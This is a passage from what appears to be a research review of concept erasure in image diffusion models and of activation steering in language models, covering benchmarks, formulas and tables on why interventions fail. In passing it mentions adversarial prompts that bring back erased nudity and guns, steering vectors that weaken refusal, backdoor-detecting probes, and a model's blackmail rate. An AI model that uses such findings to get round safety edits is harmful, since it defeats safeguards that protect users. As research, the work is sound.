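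Claims to have overcome the trade-off usually rely on broader measures. *SuMa* (2025) maps a narrow concept onto a closely related one, such as garbage trucks onto semi-trailer trucks, and reports complete erasure with no loss of usefulness. *AEGIS* (Li et al.) cancels the part of each training update that would bring the concept back, and reports going beyond the trade-off. Both papers measure what the model retains with FID, a statistical comparison of large sets of images, and a score for how well images match their prompts. A model could do well on both measures and still have lost the ability to draw donkeys. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead treats preserving neighbouring concepts as a separate goal from general image quality.

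*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* provides some independent evidence that entanglement contributes to this damage. Its method, CARE, adjusts the erased direction to avoid visual structure that the target shares with a small set of concepts to be kept. CARE helped most when the target had a distinct component. For more entangled targets, there was still a trade-off between erasing the target and preserving the other concepts. Better methods can apparently avoid much of the damage STEREO causes, but none has yet removed a closely entangled concept without noticeably damaging related ones.

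## Erasing a concept by name leaves its subtypes and attributes

People usually specify the concept to erase with a word or short phrase, such as "car". The eighth assumption is that erasing this name removes the whole concept and nothing else. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) found that a model with "car" erased may still draw a red car, and that a model with "red car" erased may no longer draw a red bus.

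Describing the target in more ways can make an erasure more thorough, which is fairly direct evidence for this diagnosis. With most methods, the extra descriptions also do more damage to other concepts.

### Sixty-four versions of each object

Saha and colleagues built the SEE benchmark for this test. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicles and furniture. A prompt can give the object a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), or leave any of these out. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. When the target is "car", the edited model should fail on all 64 car prompts and succeed on the rest.

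Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labelled each picture, and three other models answered questions such as whether it contained a car. All four models gave similar results, so the table shows only CLIP's, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test with two objects in each prompt.

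| Method | Target still drawn | Other objects drawn | Target's attribute on the second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The erased concept reappeared more often as the prompt moved further from the concept's name alone. In one example, every method erased "bird" but still produced an image of a red bird.

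Erasure did the most damage to objects similar to the target. Erasing "cup" reduced the success rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% in the four methods reported, and no method could produce a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". Models with "large bed" erased also had trouble producing a red clock, so shared words don't explain all the damage.

The losses for other objects look surprisingly large. UCE lost about 25 points here on everything outside the target, but in EraseBench it hardly harmed even similar-looking objects. SEE's longer prompts may explain the difference if they are harder for an edited model. The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

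### How one edit can miss a car and hit a bus

UCE changes the matrices that turn words into keys and values in cross-attention. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, write the goal of such edits as minimising

$$\|(W+\Delta W)(e-t)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\,P\|^2$$

where $W$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ the change, $e$ the vector for the erased word and $t$ the vector for a harmless replacement. $P$ holds the vectors of concepts to keep, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. The formula contains no pictures of cars, only vectors for words.

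A simplified edit shows what this can do to other words. The smallest change that makes $e$ produce the output of $t$ is $\Delta W = W(t-e)e^\top/\|e\|^2$. For any other word $x$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = W(t-e)\,\frac{e\cdot x}{\|e\|^2}$$

If the vectors have length 1, $x$ receives a share of the edit equal to its cosine with $e$. Suppose "vehicle" and "car" have a cosine of 0.3. Erasing "vehicle" applies only 30% of the edit to "car", so "car" may well survive. If "red car" and "red bus" have a cosine of 0.8, erasing "red car" applies 80% of the edit to "red bus".

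The results for superclasses show the same pattern. After the methods erased "vehicle", 92% to 95% of the pictures from prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 superclasses, no method got this rate below 80%. Someone who erases "vehicle" might want to keep bicycles, but it is reasonable to expect that erasing violent or sexual material will also remove its subtypes.

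### Wooden birds

For the last column of the table, Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", with the couch as the target. The unedited model already gave the second object the target's attribute 35% of the time. Erasure raised this to 52–61%. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, and the attention map for "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

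RECE removed the target most often and had the second-lowest leakage, while SPM removed it least often and had the highest. This counts against the idea that the adjective leaks because it has lost its noun and the model applies it to whatever is left. If that were the cause, the methods that remove the target most often should leak most. Giving the unedited model prompts with the noun missing would test this more directly.

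In the four methods that Saha and colleagues broke down by attribute, erasure raised the leakage rate for colour by 25 to 30 points and the rate for size by only 11 to 21. They conclude that size leaks more than colour or material, which is true of the final rates, but the unedited model already misplaced sizes 55% of the time.

### Erasing subtypes one by one

Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all the variants of an object, such as "red couch" as well as "couch", either in one edit or one after another. After the single edit, the models still generated couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one by one worked much better. None of the edited models then generated a teddy bear, although those edited with RECE and MACE still generated something like a couch.

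They don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that each edit in a sequence starts from the model that the previous edit left behind, so the part that all the variants share gets weaker every time. Suppose a single number $w$, initially 1, links the word "couch" to pictures of couches. Each edit minimises $w^2$, to weaken the link, plus the squared change from the current model, to limit damage. One edit halves $w$, so three in a row leave 0.125. A single edit for three variants minimises

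$$3w^2 + (w-1)^2$$

and leaves 0.25. The sequence erases more because the limit on damage starts afresh each time.

If this is right, sequential erasure should also harm other concepts more. Repeated erasure ruined the model in STEREO's first stage. For their sequential edits, Saha and colleagues measured only how often the target returned, so the harm to other concepts is unknown.

### A starry night without the painter's name

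Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, used SPM to erase "Van Gogh style" and then prompted the model with "A painting of starry night." The model still generated an image in Van Gogh's style. The prompt doesn't name the painter, but it resembles the title of one of his best-known paintings, and training captions probably often mention the painter and the painting together.

They compared 11 methods on 18 concepts, using prompts that name the concept and prompts that only imply it. GPT-4o wrote most of the implied prompts, trying up to five times to get the unedited model to draw the concept. The score for an implied prompt $p$ is

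$$M_2 = \lambda\,\cos\big(\text{IE}(f(p)),\,\text{IE}(f_C(p))\big)$$

where IE turns a picture into a vector, $f$ is the unedited model and $f_C$ the edited one. Here $\lambda$ is 0 if the concept still appears and 1 if it doesn't. A high score means that the concept has gone and the rest of the picture has stayed much the same.

For artistic styles, the methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on prompts that name the style and between 0.18 and 0.58 on prompts that imply it. The size of this gap means little, because the first score compares captions and the second compares images. A more informative result is that seven of the 11 methods scored exactly 0 on implied prompts for Van Gogh, which means his style still appeared every time. The highest score on implied prompts, 0.58, came from SDD, which had damaged the model so badly that it scored 0 for image quality on unrelated prompts.

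These results show that someone who wants Van Gogh's style back needs no technical skill, but not how often ordinary users would see it return, because GPT-4o tailored the prompts to elicit it. Greg Rutkowski's style was much harder to recover, with scores from 0.55 to 0.92, perhaps because he has no equally famous painting to allude to.

### Erasing along a hierarchy

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* groups target subtypes, such as macaws and bald eagles, under a parent type, "bird", and erases each group together while trying to keep the parent. This is the reverse of erasing "vehicle" and expecting cars to disappear, although one could use the method to erase a list of car types.

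The method adds a small correction to a weight matrix:

$$o = Wh + ABh$$

$h$ is the vector for the prompt and $o$ is the output. The experimenters fix $B$ in advance so that $Bh$ is close to zero for "bird", and train only $A$. The correction then has almost no effect on "bird", whatever values $A$ takes. For example, if "bird" is (1, 0), "macaw" is (0.8, 0.6) and $B$ is (0, 1), then $Bh$ is 0 for "bird" and 0.6 for "macaw".

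In the main test, the experimenters erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content at once. The method did clearly better than MACE on objects. Erased objects still appeared in 4.2% of pictures, compared with 9.2% for MACE, and accuracy on other objects was 65.0%, compared with 50.6%. But the unedited model drew the other objects correctly about 97% of the time, so it lost roughly a third of that ability when edited.

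The choice of $B$ also matters less than the theory implies. The score for how well pictures match the parent concepts was 25.19 when the experimenters trained both matrices, 26.08 when they fixed $B$ at random, and 26.21 when they chose $B$ to protect the parent. Most of the gain therefore came from training one matrix instead of two.

All the erasure tests for objects and celebrities used the prompt "a photo of the" followed by the name. A prompt that asks for a red macaw, or describes a macaw without naming it, might still produce one. The experimenters left out artistic styles because Stable Diffusion v1.4 doesn't draw most of them reliably. They also expect weaker results when the targets share no clear parent concept.

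### Describing the target with pictures as well as words

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, instead give the method a fuller description of the target. A language model writes many phrases for it, and each training step uses a random blend of their vectors:

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the blend lies between known descriptions. Each step also uses one of 200 pictures of the target, encoded at three sizes. The pictures are meant to help distinguish a gun from things that only look like one, such as a camera.

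After this erasure, none of the ordinary test prompts produced a gun, including the prompts for two subtypes, revolvers and shotguns. Two kinds of adversarial attack, which search for wording that brings the concept back, succeeded 2% and 4% of the time, compared with 20% and 47% against ESD. However, GPT-5 wrote both the training phrases and most of the test prompts, and the two sets may overlap.

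When Li and colleagues removed the blend of phrases, the success rate of the first kind of adversarial prompt rose from 2% to 38%. This is the best evidence that a single name describes too little of the concept, because nothing else in the method changed.

More phrases help some methods more than others. When Li and colleagues gave UCE the same phrases, the adversarial success rate fell from 36% to 20%, but the share of recognisable cameras fell from 87% to 40%. With their own method, that share was 92%, almost as high as with the unedited model. With Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures, it was only 40%, so using pictures isn't enough to keep cameras recognisable.

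Nudity still appeared for 8% of ordinary prompts and 40% to 42% of adversarial ones, perhaps because sexual content takes many more forms than a gun. The method also reduced Van Gogh's style to 0% on ordinary prompts, but the published examples of those prompts all name him, so the result is little evidence that the style is erased when a prompt mentions only the starry night.

### Steering at the right denoising step

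Vector steering doesn't depend on a name in the same way, but in an image model the experimenter has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders on the early, middle and final stages of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects that appeared where it was active.

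To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature $f_c$ everywhere:

$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \Delta[i,j] + \beta f_c$$

$\Delta[i,j]$ is what a cross-attention block adds to the activation at position $(i,j)$, and $\beta$ is the steering strength, adjusted to the activity at each position.

At the early stage, steering could move all the apples in "An apple in a basket" to the bottom right. At the middle stage, it changed the style but not the layout, and at the final stage it affected only fine texture. A likely reason is that early steps work on noise that could still become almost any layout, while later steps start from a picture that already has one. Poor features at the middle stage are a less likely explanation, because they still changed the style.

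The right layer for an intervention may depend on whether the prompt names the attribute. "A photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, so the model has to determine it some other way. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) found that probes predicted the pictured person's gender better from activations after self-attention, where parts of the image exchange information, than from activations after cross-attention, where the prompt enters.

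They then steered two to four self-attention layers with the probes' weights, starting at step 15, when the probes clearly beat guessing. Their measure of gender bias fell from 0.564 to 0.087, which is like going from a 90–10 split to 56–44, where an even split is ideal. Another method, which steers sparse autoencoder features, reached 0.046 for gender but did worse for race, so this doesn't show that self-attention is always the best place to steer.

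Image models can also weaken steering through the way they follow prompts. At each step they predict the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_u$), and exaggerate the difference:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_u + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

If steering shifts both predictions by $s$, their difference stays the same and the result shifts by only $s$. Steering only the first prediction shifts the result by $\omega s$, or $7.5s$ at a typical $\omega$ of 7.5. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) reports that adding a feature to both predictions made the effects inhibit each other, so it adds the feature to one and subtracts it from the other.

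*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found that steering FLUX, a newer model, at all seven steps left visible flaws, and steered only at the first five. An anime feature changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", so choosing the right steps doesn't make a feature work on every prompt.

The timing matters, but a separate vector for each step may be unnecessary. *SHIFT* (2026) calculates its vector at the first step and reuses it at every later step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) used 296 prompt pairs to compare features trained separately for each step with features shared across steps. Neither kind was clearly better when steering with both distorted the images equally.

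## The preconditions tested against the cases

The table gives the assumption that best explains each of the main failures. The last column rates the evidence for that explanation. Some well-documented failures are rated "weak" because their causes are not well documented.

| Intervention | Failure | Assumption violated | Evidence for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA vectors for personas | Opposite effect on up to half of inputs | Examples separate along one direction | Moderate: separability predicts which behaviours steer badly, but prompts that raised agreement didn't help |
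| Vector separating real from invented things | More fabrication | The detecting direction also controls | Moderate: detection was perfect, but the choice of examples may explain the reversal |
| Vectors for medical errors | No gain in accuracy | The detecting direction also controls; behaviours are independent | Weak: several explanations fit |
| Probe direction for backdoors | No better than random directions | The detecting direction also controls | Moderate: directions built from the trigger worked better |
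| Anti-sycophancy vector | Failed the strictest control test | The effect is specific to the concept | Weak: many controls resembled the vector |
| Vector about a bookshelf | Changed the blackmail rate | The effect is specific to the concept | Moderate: a clear effect, but from one control in one model |
| About 50 behaviour vectors per model | 22 to 33 side effects each, on average | Behaviours are independent | Strong: random directions had almost no effect |
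| Compliance and JSON vectors | Weaker refusal | Behaviours are independent | Strong for the side effect, weak for its cause |
| One optimised vector at four strengths | Four different tasks | Effects grow in step with strength | Strong, but only for optimised vectors |
| Straight line between two weekdays | Unrelated words halfway | Effects grow in step with strength | Strong: a curved path worked better |
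| DoLa, function vectors, task vectors | Little effect, or harm, in many models | The method and layer carry over | Strong that they don't, weak on why |
| CAA at one layer of Qwen 3 32B | Barely half of inputs steerable | One layer suits every input | Moderate: predicting the layer helped, perhaps through a "Yes"/"No" bias |
| Happiness probe at one layer | No effect on ratings | Later layers leave the change in place | Weak: the later probes may have missed the change |
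| Off-topic feature in Llama 3.3 70B | Model recovered in 3.8% of answers | Later text leaves the change in place | Strong: off-topic text triggered restarts without steering |
| Erasing "horse" or "dog" | Damage to related concepts | Concepts are independent | Moderate: the trade-off recurs across methods, but many neighbours are subtypes |
| Erasing "car" or "Van Gogh style" | Target returns in longer or indirect prompts | A concept coincides with its name | Fairly strong: training on many phrases made erasure more thorough |

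The strongest diagnoses mostly come from experiments in which changing the suspected cause also changed the failure. The evidence on separability and entanglement is mostly correlational, so counterexamples matter more there. A condition isn't sufficient if steering failed when it held, and it isn't necessary if steering worked without it.

### Separability

$d'$ measures how well positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector, while a classifier can find separation along some other direction. Neither kind of separation guarantees that the vector will control the model's behavior.

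In Gemma, the difference-in-means vector between invented and real things distinguished the two perfectly, but steering with it increased fabrication. Billa found a related gap between detection and steering for simple facts, in a tighter comparison where only the layer changed. A trained classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers didn't change the probability of the target word.

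Reversals like Gemma's have been found elsewhere. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) collected 45 vectors for which detection and control have opposite signs, three for each combination of model and concept. Reversing the sign of directions that looked inverted significantly improved a steering method that chooses directions by how well they detect the concept. The 45 vectors come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how common inversion is.

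It is harder to show that separability is unnecessary. Galeone and colleagues' refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUC of only about 0.7, but that is still well above chance, and steering with nearly all of that direction produced just four more refusals on 20 questions. Liu cites Nadaf (2026), which documents steering without decodability.

Persona vectors also sometimes work on behaviours they weren't built for. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* applied vectors from one dataset to another and measured how often they moved answers the right way. For general self-awareness, a corrigibility vector did best, at 72.6%, although its cosine with the self-awareness vector was −0.42. In four of five target datasets, the best vector was one built for a different behaviour. This suggests steering doesn't require a vector fitted to examples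 of the target behaviour. However, the comparison picks the best of several vectors after the fact, and a vector that merely pushed answers towards "Yes" would produce the same result if that happened to suit both datasets.

Optimised vectors are only partial evidence that steering doesn't require separability. Gradient descent doesn't need separated examples, but the model may still separate the concept along the resulting vector, and nobody has measured $d'$ along the vectors Hewitt trained. A vector that makes text negative would be a real counterexample if positive and negative texts overlapped along it. Separability is a useful predictor for CAA, which depends on averages of examples, but there is little reason to treat it as a requirement for steering in general.

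### Freedom from entanglement

Even when the examples are separable, a steering vector can change other behaviours that are entangled with the target. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The target behaviour depends only on the first, while refusal depends on both, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the examples separate cleanly, CAA may find exactly the right vector, (1, 0), but adding it still raises refusal by 0.6.

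Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial activations show the same difference. The signal-to-noise ratio tracked how well the true direction was recovered, but not how much the features overlapped. Of the four measures they tried, only the number of dimensions that the activation differences occupy varied with overlap, and it was the worst predictor of steerability in real models. Overlap may therefore matter little for whether steering reaches its target, but the evidence is weak because even that measure's correlation with overlap was only −0.12.

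Vectors that changed dozens of other behaviours still changed their target behaviour, so a vector doesn't have to be free of entanglement to affect its target. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, normally discards any combination of layer and strength that changes predictions on ordinary instructions too much (a KL divergence above 0.1). Without this limit, steering was more effective for refusal and hallucination, but side effects often more than doubled.

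In the benchmark, "entanglement" is the name for these side effects. If the word means only that, the claim that entanglement causes side effects is true by definition. Testing the claim requires measuring overlap before steering the model.

Low overlap isn't sufficient either. A random direction may have almost no side effects because it has almost no effect. Liu's repeat of the medical experiment in Qwen 2.5 7B is a less trivial example. The vectors for the three types of error had an average cosine of 0.34, compared with 0.82 in Llama, but accuracy still hardly changed. This is only a partial counterexample, because the overthinking vector was mostly shared with the others in Qwen, with a specificity of 0.152.

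The damage also depends on which prompts are steered. When *SteeringSafety* applied vectors only to prompts that resembled the intended kind, side effects fell with little or no loss of effectiveness, even though the vectors overlapped with other behaviours as much as before. Some side effects remained, and a model with more concepts than dimensions cannot represent them all without some overlap.

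### The right layer

If "the right layer" means the layer where steering works, the precondition is circular. It is useful only if experimenters have a criterion for the right layer that they can check before they steer.

Choosing a good layer doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Function vectors with standard settings often performed poorly at every layer, and searching all the layers again didn't make steering work on the worst persona datasets. Steering at a suitable layer can also fail because the strength is wrong. To change how often models refused questions about invented things, Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in a small Qwen model and 1 in a small Llama model. The same kind of steering had little effect on Gemma 2 9B.

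How much the choice of layer matters depends on the intervention. Fact edits worked at layers where causal tracing found little sign of the fact, and trained edits worked at some randomly chosen attention heads. Both methods optimise the edit for its location. The choice of layer matters more for a fixed vector. In Billa's demonstration, steering Gemma 2 2B towards Paris at layer 22 made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

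No proposed criterion reliably identifies the best layer to steer for every kind of behaviour. Separability can't identify it for Billa's facts, because the classifier did well at every layer. Billa recommends the layer where the logit lens most often gives the right answer. For four of five kinds of fact, steering there worked as well as at the best layer, or nearly as well. But for geography, this rule gave layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at layer 22.

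The rule also seems specific to facts. The lens found no correct answers in the first 70% to 80% of the layers, but Llama 2 7B Chat's persona vectors work best around layer 13 of 32. An experimenter who followed the rule when steering for corrigibility would avoid the layers that work well.

### Cases with two possible diagnoses

Several of the failures fit more than one explanation. The table suggests measurements that could distinguish them.

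| Case | Competing explanations | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Persona inputs that move the wrong way | The training pairs disagree, or the layer is wrong for that input | For inputs that another layer makes steerable, check whether their activation differences also agree with the vector there |
| Medical errors | Poor separability, or entanglement with reasoning | Compare steering on errors the probe recognises confidently with steering on the rest |
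| Happiness probe | Later layers remove the change, or turn it in a direction the later probes don't read | Track the whole difference between steered and unsteered activations |
| Weaker refusal with the JSON vector | The opening bracket invites an answer, or harmful requests come to look harmless | Start the unsteered model's answer with the same bracket |
| Neighbours lost after erasing "horse" | Overlapping representations, or subtypes that should disappear | Calculate overlap and preservation from donkeys and zebras alone |

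Liu has already made part of the measurement for medical errors, and found a correlation of −0.002 across questions between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering. If poor separability were the whole problem, steering should have worked better where the probe was more confident. The near-zero correlation somewhat favours entanglement, but the effect on a single question is hard to measure when the answer can only be right or wrong.

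### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In Shafran and Geva's theory, steering works if the vector changes the output strongly (capacity), the probabilities of the concept's words can change (responsiveness) and the vector favours those words (alignment). Responsiveness depends only on the text and the concept's words, while capacity and alignment also depend on the vector.

Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in different texts. In most of the models, directions for the same concept in different texts had cosine similarities below 0.2. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. In one example, a model reads that box A is blue and box B is green, and has to give the colour of box A. Steering towards "green" had 3.2 times as much effect at the earlier word "green" as at the end of the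 prompt. The end had more capacity, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

This would explain the persona failures well. If the best direction changes with the text, one averaged vector can help on some questions and do harm on others. The context also limits how much any vector can do. As long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

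The theory can't explain Hewitt's vector that steers for four tasks. It describes small steps, for which doubling the strength doubles the effect, but Hewitt's vector switches from one task to another. The theory also requires a list of words that express the concept, and there is no such list for correct medical answers.

For small steps, the product of the three factors follows from algebra. Any failure must therefore involve at least one low or negative factor. Identifying that factor helps locate the problem but doesn't by itself explain why it arose. A stronger test would be to measure the factors on the persona questions before steering, then predict which inputs will move the wrong way.

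### Billa's three regimes

Billa's theory compares two ways of reading the answer from a layer. The simpler one is the logit lens, whose accuracy is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_w\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_w = t_i\right]$$

Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $i$, $t_i$ is the correct next word, norm is the model's final rescaling, and $W_U$ is its output weights. The bracket equals 1 when the highest-scoring word $w$ is correct and 0 otherwise. $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is the same accuracy measured after a small trained network adjusts the activation.

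| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept isn't there yet, and no method will steer it |
| High | Low | Differences in means fail, but nonlinear methods or sparse autoencoder features may work |
| High | High | Differences in means work |

Gemma's fabrications seem to fit the middle row. The model's activations distinguish invented things from real ones, but removing the direction that detects this difference hardly changes what the model predicts at the final step. For "Norlandia", it still predicts "Nor", the start of the invented name. Billa expects sparse autoencoder features to be most useful in this case, but amplifying a relevant one produced no extra refusals.

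Liu applied the same framework to the medical errors. The logit lens distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a probe, and the words favoured by the steering direction made no sense at any layer. These results again suggest the middle row, and the small nonlinear network's gain of 2.8 points weakly supports that row's prediction.

The theory is less reliable outside tightly matched facts. Billa's correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 come from concepts with two possible answers and a shared question format. Across five more varied kinds of fact, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Billa also attributes the success of refusal steering at the middle layer of a small Llama model to a separability of 0.988, but high separability did not predict success for the facts.

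Billa's explanation for one of the exceptions conflicts with Shafran and Geva's theory. The lens gave the right answer for half of the prompts about gender, yet steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. In Shafran and Geva's theory, responsiveness for a probability $P$ is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. At 0.4 this is 0.49, almost the maximum of 0.5, so under their theory the small effect would have to come from capacity or alignment. The two explanations could still be compatible if the 0.4 averages prompts where "she" was nearly certain with prompts where it was nearly impossible.

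In a larger comparison, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models. Surface features such as emoji and punctuation style steered substantially worse than more abstract concepts, which also complicates the idea that concepts steer best when they correspond to clear output words. The surface features may have steered worse because a writing style requires the right token in many places, whereas Gemma's JSON format depended on a single choice at the start.

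### Signals from the steered model

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, look for signs of success while the steered model is writing. One is the branching factor, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step:

$$\bar B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{H(p_t)}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities $p_t$. If the model chooses evenly between four words, $e^H$ is 4. A collapse towards 1 suggests that the model is repeating itself. A rise can mean useful variety or mere confusion, so Jafari and colleagues add a second signal:

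$$D = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ and $\hat p$ are predictions read from an activation before and after steering, and $q$ is the prediction read from the steering vector alone. $D$ is positive when steering moves the prediction towards $q$.

They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, as the models continued the words "I think". A regression model used these signals and the steering strength to predict a combined score for concept and coherence. It explained 47% of the variation in one AI judge's scores and 54% in another's. Steering strength may account for much of this, because very strong steering usually ruins text.

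The signals come from 30 tokens of steered text, so they can help detect a failure but can't serve as a precondition checked before steering. They could also miss two of the failures in the table. Gemma's detecting vector promotes a mixed set of words, so $D$ could be high even as fabrication increases. Llama's restarts may come after the first 30 tokens, when the off-topic text would already have been scored as a success.

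Jafari and colleagues also tried rotating activations towards the steering vector instead of adding it, which preserves the activation's length. This improved CAA's scores in both models, for example from 0.22 to 0.28 in the smaller one. For sparse autoencoder features, it helped in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Some failures may therefore come from adding the vector without accounting for the activation's length, even if the vector's direction is good.

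### Language and image models

Research on image models has a measure that the language studies lack, the entanglement coefficient κ, which estimates how much of a concept's region in activation space other concepts also occupy. Experimenters can calculate it before they make an edit. Language researchers mostly compare directions instead, and the plain cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects.

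κ could also capture an asymmetry that the cosine misses. Suppose 10% of thorough answers have activations close to those of answers that disclose uncertainty, while 80% of the uncertain answers are close to thorough ones. κ is then 0.1 for thoroughness and 0.8 for uncertainty. This might help predict which of two behaviours will suffer more. κ is never negative, though, so it can't predict whether a side effect will be an increase or a decrease.

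Researchers could try this with the unsteered answers that Ong and colleagues have already scored for 67 behaviours. But one answer can be thorough, polite and cautious at once, while a test picture usually shows one main object. The regions might therefore overlap so much that κ is close to 1 for every behaviour, as the substitute estimate was in FLUX.

Language studies control for general disturbance better than image studies do. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with random vectors that disturbed neutral predictions equally. The main image studies check unrelated concepts after an erasure, but they don't compare the erasure with an equally disruptive random edit, so some of the damage to donkeys could come from changing the model at all. STEREO's erasure of "horse" also badly damaged unrelated concepts, which shows that general damage can be substantial.

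To test whether shared representation explains why erasing "horse" also damages donkeys, a researcher could make random changes to the same weights, scaled to alter the predicted noise on neutral prompts as much as the real edit does. If shared representation is the cause, the model should generate donkeys better after the random changes than after the erasure. Erasing an unrelated word, such as "teapot", with the same method would be a stricter control, because it would also include any damage the method does regardless of its target. In FLUX, Erased Stable Diffusion hardly damaged unrelated concepts, so general disturbance probably can't explain most of the damage to related concepts there.
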